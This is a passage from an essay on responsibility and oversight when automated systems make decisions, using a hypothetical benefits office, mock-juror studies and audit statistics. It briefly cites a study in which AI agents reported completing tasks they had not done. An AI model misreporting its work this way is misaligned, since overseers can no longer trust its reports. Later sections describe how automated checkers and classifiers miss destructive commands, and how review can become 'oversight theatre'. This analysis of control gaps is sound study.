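The office might try to avoid these difficulties by making each clerk sign a statement accepting responsibility for everything she approves. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, defend a similar idea for military robots that choose their own goals. They agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to blame the programmers and pointless to blame the robot. But they think a president or a general could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the robots do, as a condition of holding office. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to the responsibility of a ship's captain,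 who takes the blame for her officers' actions even when nobody can show that she caused them.

Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such robots. They expect that a commander who faced punishment would take care that the robots behaved properly, and they say nobody should deploy them unless someone is willing to sign.

Applied to the benefits office, the argument has two premises:

1. People can make themselves responsible for something by agreeing to be, if they agree freely and know what they are agreeing to.
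2. When the clerk took the job, she agreed in this way to be responsible for every suspension she approved.

Premise 2 is false of most clerks. Unlike a president, who receives power and prestige in return for signing and can refuse to deploy the robots, a clerk gets neither, and the system will run whether she signs or not. Champagne and Tonkens also say that people forced to accept responsibility are not liable, and that the person who forced them arguably is. This would excuse a clerk who signed to keep her job. They suggest that frontline soldiers could formally record their unwillingness to use the robots, which is close to what the clerk who protested did. The hasty clerk may have signed freely, but she would be to blame even without a signature.

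Premise 1 is also doubtful, at least for blame. Kiener (2025) thinks that people can take on responsibility by declaring that they do, much as they take on an obligation by promising, but he defends this for answerability and not for blame. Blame requires fault, so signing cannot make the clerk a fitting target of blame if she was not at fault, just as announcing that you deserve to be hated does not make you hateful. If she was at fault, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything.

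Criminal law sometimes punishes people who are not at fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma. Punishing a faultless commander for a massacre would be much harder to defend. Giving commanders more freedom to decline responsibility would make the arrangement fairer, but nobody would be responsible when they declined.

Taking on answerability is less demanding. A person who does so owes the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology and an effort to prevent the same thing from happening again. She can take it on after the harm has occurred, but she must have had some part in building or using the system. A stranger who claimed responsibility would have nothing to explain and might insult the family. The family gains a claim on the person who answers to them and can decide when to release her from it. An office could also make answerability a condition of certain jobs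 without unfairly blaming people who have done nothing wrong.

This suits the careful clerk, who resembles the lorry driver in the case from which Kiener develops his account. The driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We wouldn't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. The careful clerk can tell the family what she read and what she missed. The clerk with a quota can apologise, but she can honestly explain only that she did not read their file. The family would have to ask whoever set the quota why nobody read it.

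Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. That may be true of answerability, but that abundance would not help a family if the clerk, the manager and the provider each referred them to one of the others.

### The moral crumple zone

The clerk is an obvious person to blame because she was the last to handle the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they absorb protects the system.

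One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and the reactor's cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems at the plant, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

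The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Nothing in the control room showed them that a worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The managers had known for weeks that the pipe where the trouble began was causing problems, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish argues that focusing on the operators hides the control that designers, managers and regulators had.

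Something similar could happen in the benefits office, where internal reviewers might conclude that the clerk "approved the suspension without opening the file" and recommend more training. The finding would be accurate for three of the four clerks, but training would not give two of them more time. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. They warn that letting a person only stop a system or allow it to proceed can mask failures in the design of the workflow. A quota that makes reading impossible is a workflow failure, even if the record makes the clerk look careless.

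Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that content moderators on social networks take on responsibility without power. Software decides which posts they see, and they tick boxes that correspond to company policy while the company presses them to work faster. He argues that the executives and engineers who design the process should bear the responsibility instead.

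These objections apply well to the clerk with a quota and the clerk who protested, but not to the hasty clerk, who had time to read the file and the power to reject the suggestion. If she called herself a moral crumple zone, she would be using the idea to avoid blame she deserves. The careful clerk would become a moral crumple zone if the office made an example of her for the kind of mistake it should have expected even good clerks to make.

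### Whom people blame

Several experiments show how members of the public judge a professional who works with an AI system. They concern doctors, because American juries often have to decide whether a doctor was negligent. (The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt for their own choices, which is a different question.)

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can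 Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The average ratings were:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
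| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. This is unsurprising, since that doctor departed from both the machine's advice and normal practice. More surprisingly, a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose got no clear credit for it, and in the 2020 experiment was rated slightly lower than one who accepted the unusual advice. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller in 2023 (0.71 points) than in 2020 (1.90 points), so attitudes may be changing.

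Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for a missed brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That fell to 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to almost three-quarters when the system had found it.

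A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether reading a scan twice protects a radiologist from blame. In the story, an AI system flagged a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleeding. The patient then received a stroke drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, of 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the AI flagged it.

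The benefits clerk agreed with her system when it was wrong, like the radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI or the doctor who accepted the harmful advice. If people judge clerks as they judge doctors, they will probably be fairly lenient with her, though many will still blame her. They would be harsher with a clerk who rejected a suspension that turned out to be correct. A clerk who only wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to approve, whatever the file contained.

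The main question in each experiment was about the doctor alone. The results do not show how people would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the company that built the system, so we cannot tell from them whether observers treat the doctor as a moral crumple zone.

### Whom they should blame

A jury's verdict can make a doctor liable, so these experiments help predict liability. They don't show that the jurors blame the right people, and some of the patterns are easier to justify than others.

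It is reasonable to blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed that an AI system had flagged, because the flag was evidence that something was wrong. How much more depends on how often the system raises false alarms. If nine in ten flagged scans turn out to be normal, a good radiologist has to overrule most of the system's flags. Jurors need to know the system's error rates, and they do seem to use such information. In a Brown University study, when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once researchers told them how often the system's all-clear results were wrong.

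Agreement with a machine should count in a person's favour only if the person looked. If two independent readers both miss a bleed, there is some reason to think it was hard to see. The hasty clerk's agreement is no evidence of how hard the error was to find, because she did not open the file. People who know only that she and the system agreed may blame her too little. They may also blame the clerk with a quota too much if they know only that she spent 25 seconds on a decision about a family's income. To judge either clerk fairly, they would need to know how long she spent on the file, how long she could have spent, and whether she or anyone else had warned the manager.

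The careful clerk faces the opposite danger of being blamed for an understandable mistake, because errors look obvious once someone has pointed them out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes an understandable failure to notice an abnormality from a negligent one, and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to explain the difference to a jury. Once an expert has pointed to the abnormality, the jurors can see it too, and they wonder how someone with years of training could have missed it. They would probably wonder the same about the clerk if a lawyer showed them the family's bank statement with the ferry payment highlighted.

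The office could test this by giving twenty other clerks the same file, without the highlighting, and ten minutes each. If four of them also missed the payment, the careful clerk made an ordinary mistake, and she owes the family an explanation but does not deserve their blame. If all twenty found it, she may have been less careful than she thought.

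## Controlling the rules and the samples instead of each output

The careful clerk had ten minutes for the family's file, but her office can spend that long on only 2,100 of its 50,000 recommendations a week. People can still control the rules for the rest. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in bulk and then changes the system, the task or the staffing.

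### What a random sample can measure

Suppose a manager wants to know whether fewer than 1% of the recommended suspensions are wrong. She picks some at random and has investigators ring the families and their employers. If the true error rate is p, the chance that one random recommendation is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants a sample so large that, if the error rate really were p, she would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

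n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the answer is 298.1, so she needs 299 cases. If the investigators find no errors in them, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Stricter limits need much larger samples:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors found | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 |

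The ten clerks together work 350 hours a week, so testing the 0.1% limit would take all of them nearly a week and a half. The size of the caseload hardly affects how many cases must be checked, so an office with five million recommendations could also test the 1% limit with 299 cases.

In this office 2% of recommendations are wrong, so a sample of 299 would contain about six errors. The chance of finding none is about 1 in 400, so the manager would almost certainly learn that she cannot promise an error rate below 1%. She would learn less about the true number of errors, because six in 299 is compatible with anything from about 370 to 2,150 a week. Correcting those six would still leave 994 families without money they are owed.

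The formula also assumes that the investigators recognise every error they meet. If they recognise only 80%, the manager needs 373 clean cases instead of 299. A larger sample does not help detect errors that leave no trace in the evidence the investigators use.

Audits of American food benefits show how much depends on that evidence. Every state must check random samples of cases from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that when households receive benefits, auditors re-interview them and collect new information. When a state has denied, suspended or ended benefits, federal regulations (eCFR) require the reviewer to check the stated reason against the household's case record, and permit contact with the household only in certain instances. A reviewer who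 followed that procedure in the benefits office could read a file with no ferry tickets and confirm the suspension as correct.

The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) notes that SNAP's headline error rate also leaves out benefits that states wrongly deny altogether. States check those decisions separately, sometimes in small numbers. West Virginia OIG's *April 2025 Report* (2025) records 40 completed reviews of denied or stopped SNAP benefits in one month. Finding no errors in 40 cases would rule out only error rates above about 7%, although a year of error-free reviews at that pace would rule out rates above 0.6%.

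### Sending reviewers where errors are likely

The clerks can protect more families if they know which files to read. Suppose the office gives every recommendation a risk score, and the 2,100 riskiest contain 60% of the errors. Those files include 600 wrongful suspensions, and careful clerks who catch 80% of them stop 480, compared with about 34 when they read 2,100 files at random and 140 when they skimmed everything. But 520 families still lose their money, because the clerks miss 120 errors in the files they read and never see the other 400.

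*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a score for how biased each hiring decision is. It reports that the 5% of decisions with the highest scores included 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%.

Chohlas-Wood simulated a similar approach for SNAP, using records in which auditors had already found the errors. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of the benefits. In the simulation, a statistical model ranked cases by risk, and an imaginary AI tool flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a payslip. Reviewers guided by both brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6% below that threshold, compared with 25 using the risk model alone and 19 using the AI flags alone. At the median, using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as using both.

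Much of that saving comes from the simulation's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Nobody has yet shown that an AI tool can flag SNAP errors so reliably. The simulation also sensibly assumes that the tool cannot detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

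The ferry family has the same problem in reverse, because their file leaves out facts in their favour. If the office calculates its risk score from the same travel data that produced the recommendation, the score will miss such families too. Most of the 400 errors that nobody sees may then involve families who travel by ferry. The clerks still find hundreds of errors a week in the files they read, so their managers have good reason to think the arrangement is working.

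Some offices would use the system's own confidence as the score and send only uncertain outputs to a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows that the number of outputs sent to review can then depend heavily on how the system is set up. She had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups, and compared the results with labels from human coders. The setups were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%. But a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer would have sent 41% of outputs under one setup and 0.9% under another. Under the second setup, nearly every output scored close to 1, including those that disagreed with the human coders. The program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so this does not prove that the model was overconfident. Even so, a manager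 who saw only that 0.9% of outputs were "uncertain" would have been badly misled about how often the system disagreed with the human coders.

Keeping some of the clerks' time for random cases would partly remedy this. If they read the 1,800 riskiest files and 300 chosen at random from the rest, they would stop at most about 70 fewer errors among the risky files than if they read only risky ones. But the random files would contain two or three errors that the score had missed. If one of these involved a ferry and the clerk rang the family, the office would learn about a type of error that its score could not reveal.

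### Limits, stop conditions and appeals

Limits on what the system can do prevent some errors, so nobody has to catch them. They are most useful where a mistake is hard to undo. The office can repay the family's arrears next month, but that won't return a flat they have lost. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that an AI agent that asks a person for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying them and gives them no control. The office could bar the system from stopping any payment until three weeks after a warning letter.

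An organisation can also limit how much work reaches its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important work or hire more reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions need not join the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also argues for restricting the inflow, because review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. A cap of 2,100 suspensions a week would let the clerks read every file, but many emigrants would be paid for longer.

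A limit does not protect against harms its writers did not foresee. For those, the office needs a stop condition, which halts the system when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Suppose investigators check 299 random recommendations a week, and the system stops if they find 12 or more errors. At the usual 2% error rate, they would find about six on average, and the system would stop needlessly about one week in fifty. If a faulty update doubled the error rate, they would find about 12 on average, so the system would have only about an even chance of stopping in the first week. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

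Anthropic uses a simpler stop condition in Claude Code. The program goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three of the agent's actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. Yorke notes that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use under specified risk conditions. Someone still has to measure the risk and have the authority to act on it when the backlog is growing.

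Families know whether they are at home, which clerks, scores and samples of files may not reveal. An appeal gives the office this information, but few people appeal, and by then their payments have already stopped. The office would do better to ask families before suspending any payments. If 70% of the 1,000 entitled families answered a warning letter with proof, clerks would need to read only the replies, and 700 families would keep their money, compared with 480 under the risk score.

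American states must already warn households before stopping their SNAP benefits. The federal agency in charge, the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), counts a missing, late or unclear notice as a separate error. But the 300 families who don't reply may include people who are ill, cannot read the letter or have moved. They may also be the people least able to survive a month without the money, so not replying should not count as proof that a family has emigrated.

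### Who checks the checker?

An automated checker can examine all 50,000 recommendations without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 14% for human testers. This result favors automated checking, but it may not justify leaving all the checking to machines.

However, a checker can only assess the information it receives. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic's classifier allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. One command ran a tool that also overwrote the project's source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. A different checker blocked both after it received a short report of what each command did in an isolated test environment.

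Without new evidence, a checker may repeat the mistake it should catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders, though the coders may sometimes have been wrong.

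Suppose the benefits office buys a checker that normally catches 89% of errors. If it caught 89% of all 1,000 wrongful suspensions, 110 families would lose their money. But suppose 400 of the errors occur because the travel data leave out ferries, and the checker relies on the same data. It then catches none of those 400 and 534 of the other 600. That leaves 466 families without money, over four times as many as the managers expected.

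Some AI developers may already be close to this position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of a model read another's output. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to miss the same errors.

Somebody therefore has to check the checker. Each layer of checking can be much smaller than the one below, so the layers need not continue forever. The checker reads 50,000 recommendations, investigators examine a few hundred that it approved, and a supervisor repeats a few dozen of their investigations. FNS's *SNAP Quality Control* also describes layered checking, in a two-tier process with both state and federal reviews. Layered checking works only if the people at the top have better evidence, since a supervisor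 who rereads the same file will tend to make the same mistake.

Managers can also test an automated checker the way they would test a clerk, by planting errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that human reviewers who miss planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain. But the test covers only errors that the managers have thought of, so a manager who has never heard of the ferry problem will not plant a case in which a family came home by ferry.

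### An agenda for a secretary

Unlike the benefits system, which makes only one kind of recommendation, an AI agent that plans its own work can take many kinds of action, so its user cannot simply set a threshold for each. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum and colleagues propose that the user write a "normative agenda", a structured statement of what the agent is for and what should guide it.

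They imagine the head of a research group who has an AI agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, answering routine ones, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. If she had to approve every reply, she might as well write them herself. During one week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full schedule or a late request. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled her diary. By Friday, the agent has turned away most of the students she is supposed to supervise.

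An agenda has four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, they might include:

- **Purposes:** keep her time free for research, but give supervision priority when the two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** decline meetings on her behalf, but never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
- **Considerations:** she is committed to mentoring students and to protecting her collaborators' confidential work.
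- **Escalation triggers:** ask her before refusing the same student twice, or when a request resembles nothing the agent has handled before.

The considerations express her distal reasons, meaning the plans and commitments behind her individual choices. They guide the agent where no rule settles what to do, and they allow exceptions. She may be happy for the agent to decline unexpected requests from journalists, unless the journalist is an old collaborator. Much of their content comes from her roles as a supervisor, colleague and employee, so she does not have to invent it all.

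She also does not have to get the agenda right the first time. In the specification phase she writes it, perhaps testing it on simulated messages. In the runtime phase the agent works within it. In the inspection phase she looks at what the agent did over many cases, finds that students no longer appear in her diary, and changes the agenda. She may discover an expectation that she didn't know she had to write down. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. A round may take a day or cover months of work.

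The system must meet three requirements for the cycle to work. It must accept an agenda made of reasons and exceptions, which they call articulability. A system that accepted only a fixed list of forbidden words would not meet this requirement. It must keep records that let her compare many actions with the agenda, which they call inspectability. A million correct explanations would not be enough if nobody could read them. It must also be modifiable, so that her changes take effect reliably and soon. If each change required months of retraining, she would keep inspecting behaviour that she had already tried to correct.

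The benefits office could use the same idea to look for patterns. Each suspension of a family with a flight out and no flight back may look defensible by itself. But if a manager grouped the suspensions by town and found that they clustered around a ferry port, she would have a reason to investigate before anyone read a bank statement. This goes a little further than Baum and colleagues, who restrict their account to one person supervising one or more agents and leave institutions for later work.

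### Rare disasters and changing conditions

Looking for patterns does not help with a disaster that happens once. If the secretary's agent sends one confidential manuscript to a rival, her inspection on Friday comes too late. Random samples also do little to catch rare errors. In the benefits office, an error that leaves a family homeless once in 100,000 recommendations would happen about every two weeks. Ruling out an error rate that high would take a random sample of about 300,000 cases with no such error, which is everything the system produces in six weeks.

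Short tests of AI agents are even less informative. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) counted how often agents did damage when repeating administrative tasks. On one task, they did damage in 4 of 32 runs, so a single test would probably have missed it. On several others, they did none in eight runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 37%.

Baum and colleagues would handle rare disasters with boundaries and escalation triggers, which apply before the agent acts. That is the right point to stop a disaster, but it only works if somebody has imagined the disaster or the agent detects that the case is unusual. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete, and hope that triggers for novelty and uncertainty will bring a person back in. The ferry family's case shows the limits of such triggers, because it did not look unusual to the system.

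Error rates can also change with conditions. If a new ferry route opens in June, the rate that the office measured in March no longer applies. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) allows automation only when reviewers have checked enough recent decisions; otherwise, people must handle the cases. In one of its tests, auditing 5% of automated decisions meant that people reviewed 27.0% of all cases in total. Auditing 10% reduced that total to 23.2%, presumably because the extra audits justified more automation. At an audit rate of 30%, the total rose to 37.6%.

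Risk scores also go out of date. *PairAudit* (2026) tests a method that uses part of the review budget to check whether a second way of choosing cases works better than the original score. On one network attack dataset, reviewers corrected about 1,098 errors when they followed the original score and about 1,887 when they used the new method with the same budget. The whole gain came from types of errors that were missing from the earlier data.

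The agenda's cycle is a reasonable answer to gradual change if someone inspects often enough and the system can be modified. It cannot help the people harmed before the next inspection. The office could reduce how many people are harmed by starting a new rule in one district, or by warning families for longer until it has fresh results.

### Inspection for show

The research-group head could also write a good agenda, glance at a chart every Friday and change nothing. Managers in the benefits office could sign a quarterly report on 299 cases without asking what caused the errors. Both would produce plenty of documents, which might satisfy a regulator even though the system hadn't changed. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and accept that their proposal is vulnerable to it.

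They reply that three features make the pretence easier to recognise. A real agenda gives reasons, so an outsider can tell it from a checklist. Real inspection compares the agent's behaviour over time with those reasons. And the person in charge must still answer for the results, however complete the paperwork. They do not claim that these features prevent the pretence, and an outsider still has to look for it. Making the person in charge answer for the results is also more useful after a harm than before one.

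Other tests can show more directly whether reviewers are really inspecting the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each case while approving as many as before, or who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. The paper warns that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. For the research-group head, a better test might be to insert a simulated week in which the agent turns away every student, and see whether she notices.

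Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding instead. Independent auditors would choose pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from an AI. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. A small sample is enough when the problem is widespread. If staff could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one piece they could not explain. An auditor in the benefits office could similarly choose a rule and ask the manager why it exists, whom it might harm and what would make her change it. Good answers would not prove that she acts on what she knows, but failing to answer would suggest that she does not understand the rule.

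Inspectors also need records from outside the system they are inspecting. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. If the secretary agent wrote its own weekly summary, its owner could read every word and still not learn about the students unless she compared the summary with her diary.

All this takes time, and Baum and colleagues insist that employers must provide it. They also think that current agents do not fully meet their three demands. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight until the agent can support it. The benefits system is simpler and might meet the demands sooner, since its managers could add ferry records, change a threshold overnight and count suspensions by town.

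## Whether control over the rules restores responsibility

In a hypothetical variation on the benefits office case, clerks no longer approve suspensions. The system stops payments by itself, under rules written by one senior manager, who accepts that about 2% of suspensions will be wrong. Each week investigators check 299 suspensions at random, and the system halts if they find 12 or more errors. In a normal week it suspends 50,000 payments, about 1,000 of them wrongly. This week, the family who came home by ferry is among those whose payments are wrongly suspended.

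On Himmelreich's account, the manager must answer for the risk she took, but she is not, strictly speaking, responsible for what happened to any one family. Does she have to answer to this family, whom she has never heard of?

### Answering without fault

Kiener thinks she does. He first set out his theory in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), and Baum and colleagues, of whom he is one, apply it to people who control an AI agent by writing and revising its instructions. Applied to the manager, the argument has four premises:

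1. Her role gives her a duty to guard against wrongful suspensions.
2. She carries out that duty by setting the rules, inspecting the results and revising the rules.
3. A person who causes a type of harm that she had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if she was not at fault.
4. Her rules helped to cause the family's suspension.

It follows that she must answer for the suspension.

The duty in premise 1 comes with her position rather than from a contract, so she has it even though her job description doesn't mention ferries.

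Premise 2 explains why it doesn't matter that the manager never saw the family's file. Nobody who oversees 50,000 decisions a week can foresee each one, so if responsibility required this, no one would be responsible. Baum and colleagues ask whether her rules protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the results as often as the risk warranted. They hold that her role requires nothing more, as long as she really does this and doesn't deploy a system that nobody can oversee. That seems slightly too generous. If the mother's letter of complaint reaches the manager, she ought to act on it, even if her rules don't mention letters.

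Premise 3 is the controversial one. Kiener supports it with the lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do something we had reason to do, the reason remains. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but couldn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The driver took every precaution and the child died anyway. Kiener argues that, for the same reasons he took those precautions, the driver must now do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents, acknowledging his role and telling them what care he took. They can demand this of him even if they already know he was careful.

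Kiener borrows the word "strict" from law, where it means that responsibility does not require intention, recklessness or negligence. But strict answerability is milder than strict liability. A driver who shows he was careful has answered for what happened, and nobody should blame him. Under strict liability, he would have to pay or suffer a penalty however careful he had been.

Answering is also something one person owes to another, and Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* treats all responsibility this way. The manager may owe explanations to an auditor and a minister too, but she must still answer to the family after reporting to them. She can't refuse on the grounds that the software is too opaque for anyone to explain. Baum and colleagues hold that people keep the right to an answer even if a technical explanation is impossible. If she has no justification or excuse to offer,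 she can at least acknowledge what happened and apologise.

### An error nobody could have foreseen

Suppose the travel data used to include ferries. The manager tested the data carefully, and they were complete. Then a ferry company's computer failed overnight without warning, and the system suspended the family's payment before anyone could have noticed.

David Shoemaker would say that the manager has nothing to answer for. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement. It does so if she still stands by her reason for causing it, or if, looking back, she has grounds to change how she makes decisions. The manager had no reason to suspend this family, and her way of making decisions was fine. Shoemaker adds that people can answer for ignoring a reason only if they had access to it, which requires both the ability to respond to it and the opportunity to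 do so in the situation itself. The manager had no such opportunity on the night of the failure.

Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but he distinguishes the chance to respond at the moment of the harm from the earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The manager lacked the first but had the second when she tested the data and wrote her rules. The reasons for taking those precautions were the same as the reasons against cutting off an entitled family.

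This shows that the manager could respond to the reasons against wrongful suspensions in general. But she did respond to them, as well as anyone could. Shoemaker might therefore reply that she answers for her precautions, and that once she has shown they were good, she has nothing left to answer for. He could also agree that she should ring the family to apologise, but deny that they have a *right* to make her.

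Kiener would say that the right is what matters, because a manager who treated the suspension as bad luck that had nothing to do with her would disrespect the family. He presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the lorry driver, and admits that the argument is not conclusive. It is plausible, but it gives little reason for someone who thinks the driver owes the parents only sympathy to change their mind.

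The dispute matters less for people who set rules than for lorry drivers. Unlike the driver, the manager has a policy of accepting a 2% error rate, and she would probably defend it if asked. The ordinary errors it allows therefore reflect her judgement, so she seems answerable for them even by Shoemaker's test. She also gets a new report every week and can change the rules after reading it. In her case, the two philosophers disagree only about freak events like the computer failure.

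### A rate and a person

The manager might truthfully tell the family that she knew that about 1,000 families would lose money this week but had no idea that theirs would be one of them. Governments often make decisions like this. A minister who sets a speed limit at 70 miles per hour instead of 60 can expect more people to die on the roads, but few of us would say that the minister had wronged a particular passenger who died.

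But a driver's own choices usually come between the speed limit and the crash, whereas the benefits office stops the family's money itself. Vaccination is a closer comparison, because the health service itself gives the injection that, very rarely, seriously harms someone. This is acceptable because each child has better prospects with the vaccine than without it, and nobody can tell beforehand which child it will harm. If a cheap test could identify those children, vaccinating them anyway would be indefensible.

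Neither fact has a clear counterpart in the benefits office. If the 1,000 errors were spread evenly over five million claimants, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of wrongly losing money in a given week. A claimant might accept that risk in exchange for a scheme that catches fraud. But suppose 400 of the errors fall on 20,000 families who fly abroad and come home by ferry. Their chance is 1 in 50, a hundred times the average, and they gain no more from the scheme than anyone else. The manager can't justify the risk to them by quoting the average.

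She could also send warning letters to find out whom her rules are about to harm. At the reply rate assumed earlier, the letters would identify 700 of the 1,000 families before they lost anything, so she doesn't know which families she will wrong largely because she hasn't asked them.

Some people would object to the rule even if it spread the risk evenly and letters didn't help. They think the office owes each family a judgement about that family, not about people with similar flights. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong to make him pay on that evidence alone. It still seems wrong if only 20 people paid, although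 the chance is then 98%, the same as for a family on the manager's list.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer criticises this way of thinking in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that supposedly individual judgements also rest on generalisations. A payslip from a local employer shows that a claimant is at home only because people with such payslips usually are. Individual judgement can also be less accurate than a rule. If clerks who read every file wrongly suspended payments to 1,500 families a week, and the rule wrongly suspended payments to 1,000, insisting on clerks would leave 500 more families without their income each week.

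Schauer seems right that no decision can avoid generalisations. But the spectator can still fairly complain that the case against him would have been the same if he had bought a ticket. The ferry family can make the same complaint about the flight data. The office owes them a procedure in which their own circumstances can change the result before they lose their money. It can provide this by having a clerk read every file or, usually more cheaply, by sending a warning letter and having someone deal with the replies.

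The people who deal with the replies need some freedom to depart from the rules. Schmitz and Bryson cite the political scientist Michael Lipsky and the economist Herbert Simon for the view that nobody can write instructions for every case an official will meet. They also draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who thinks public services benefit when officials have different moral outlooks and correct one another. Under the manager's rules, one outlook governs all 50,000 cases, so if she is a little too suspicious of people who travel, her suspicion affects every case involving them.

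### Everyone who had a hand in it

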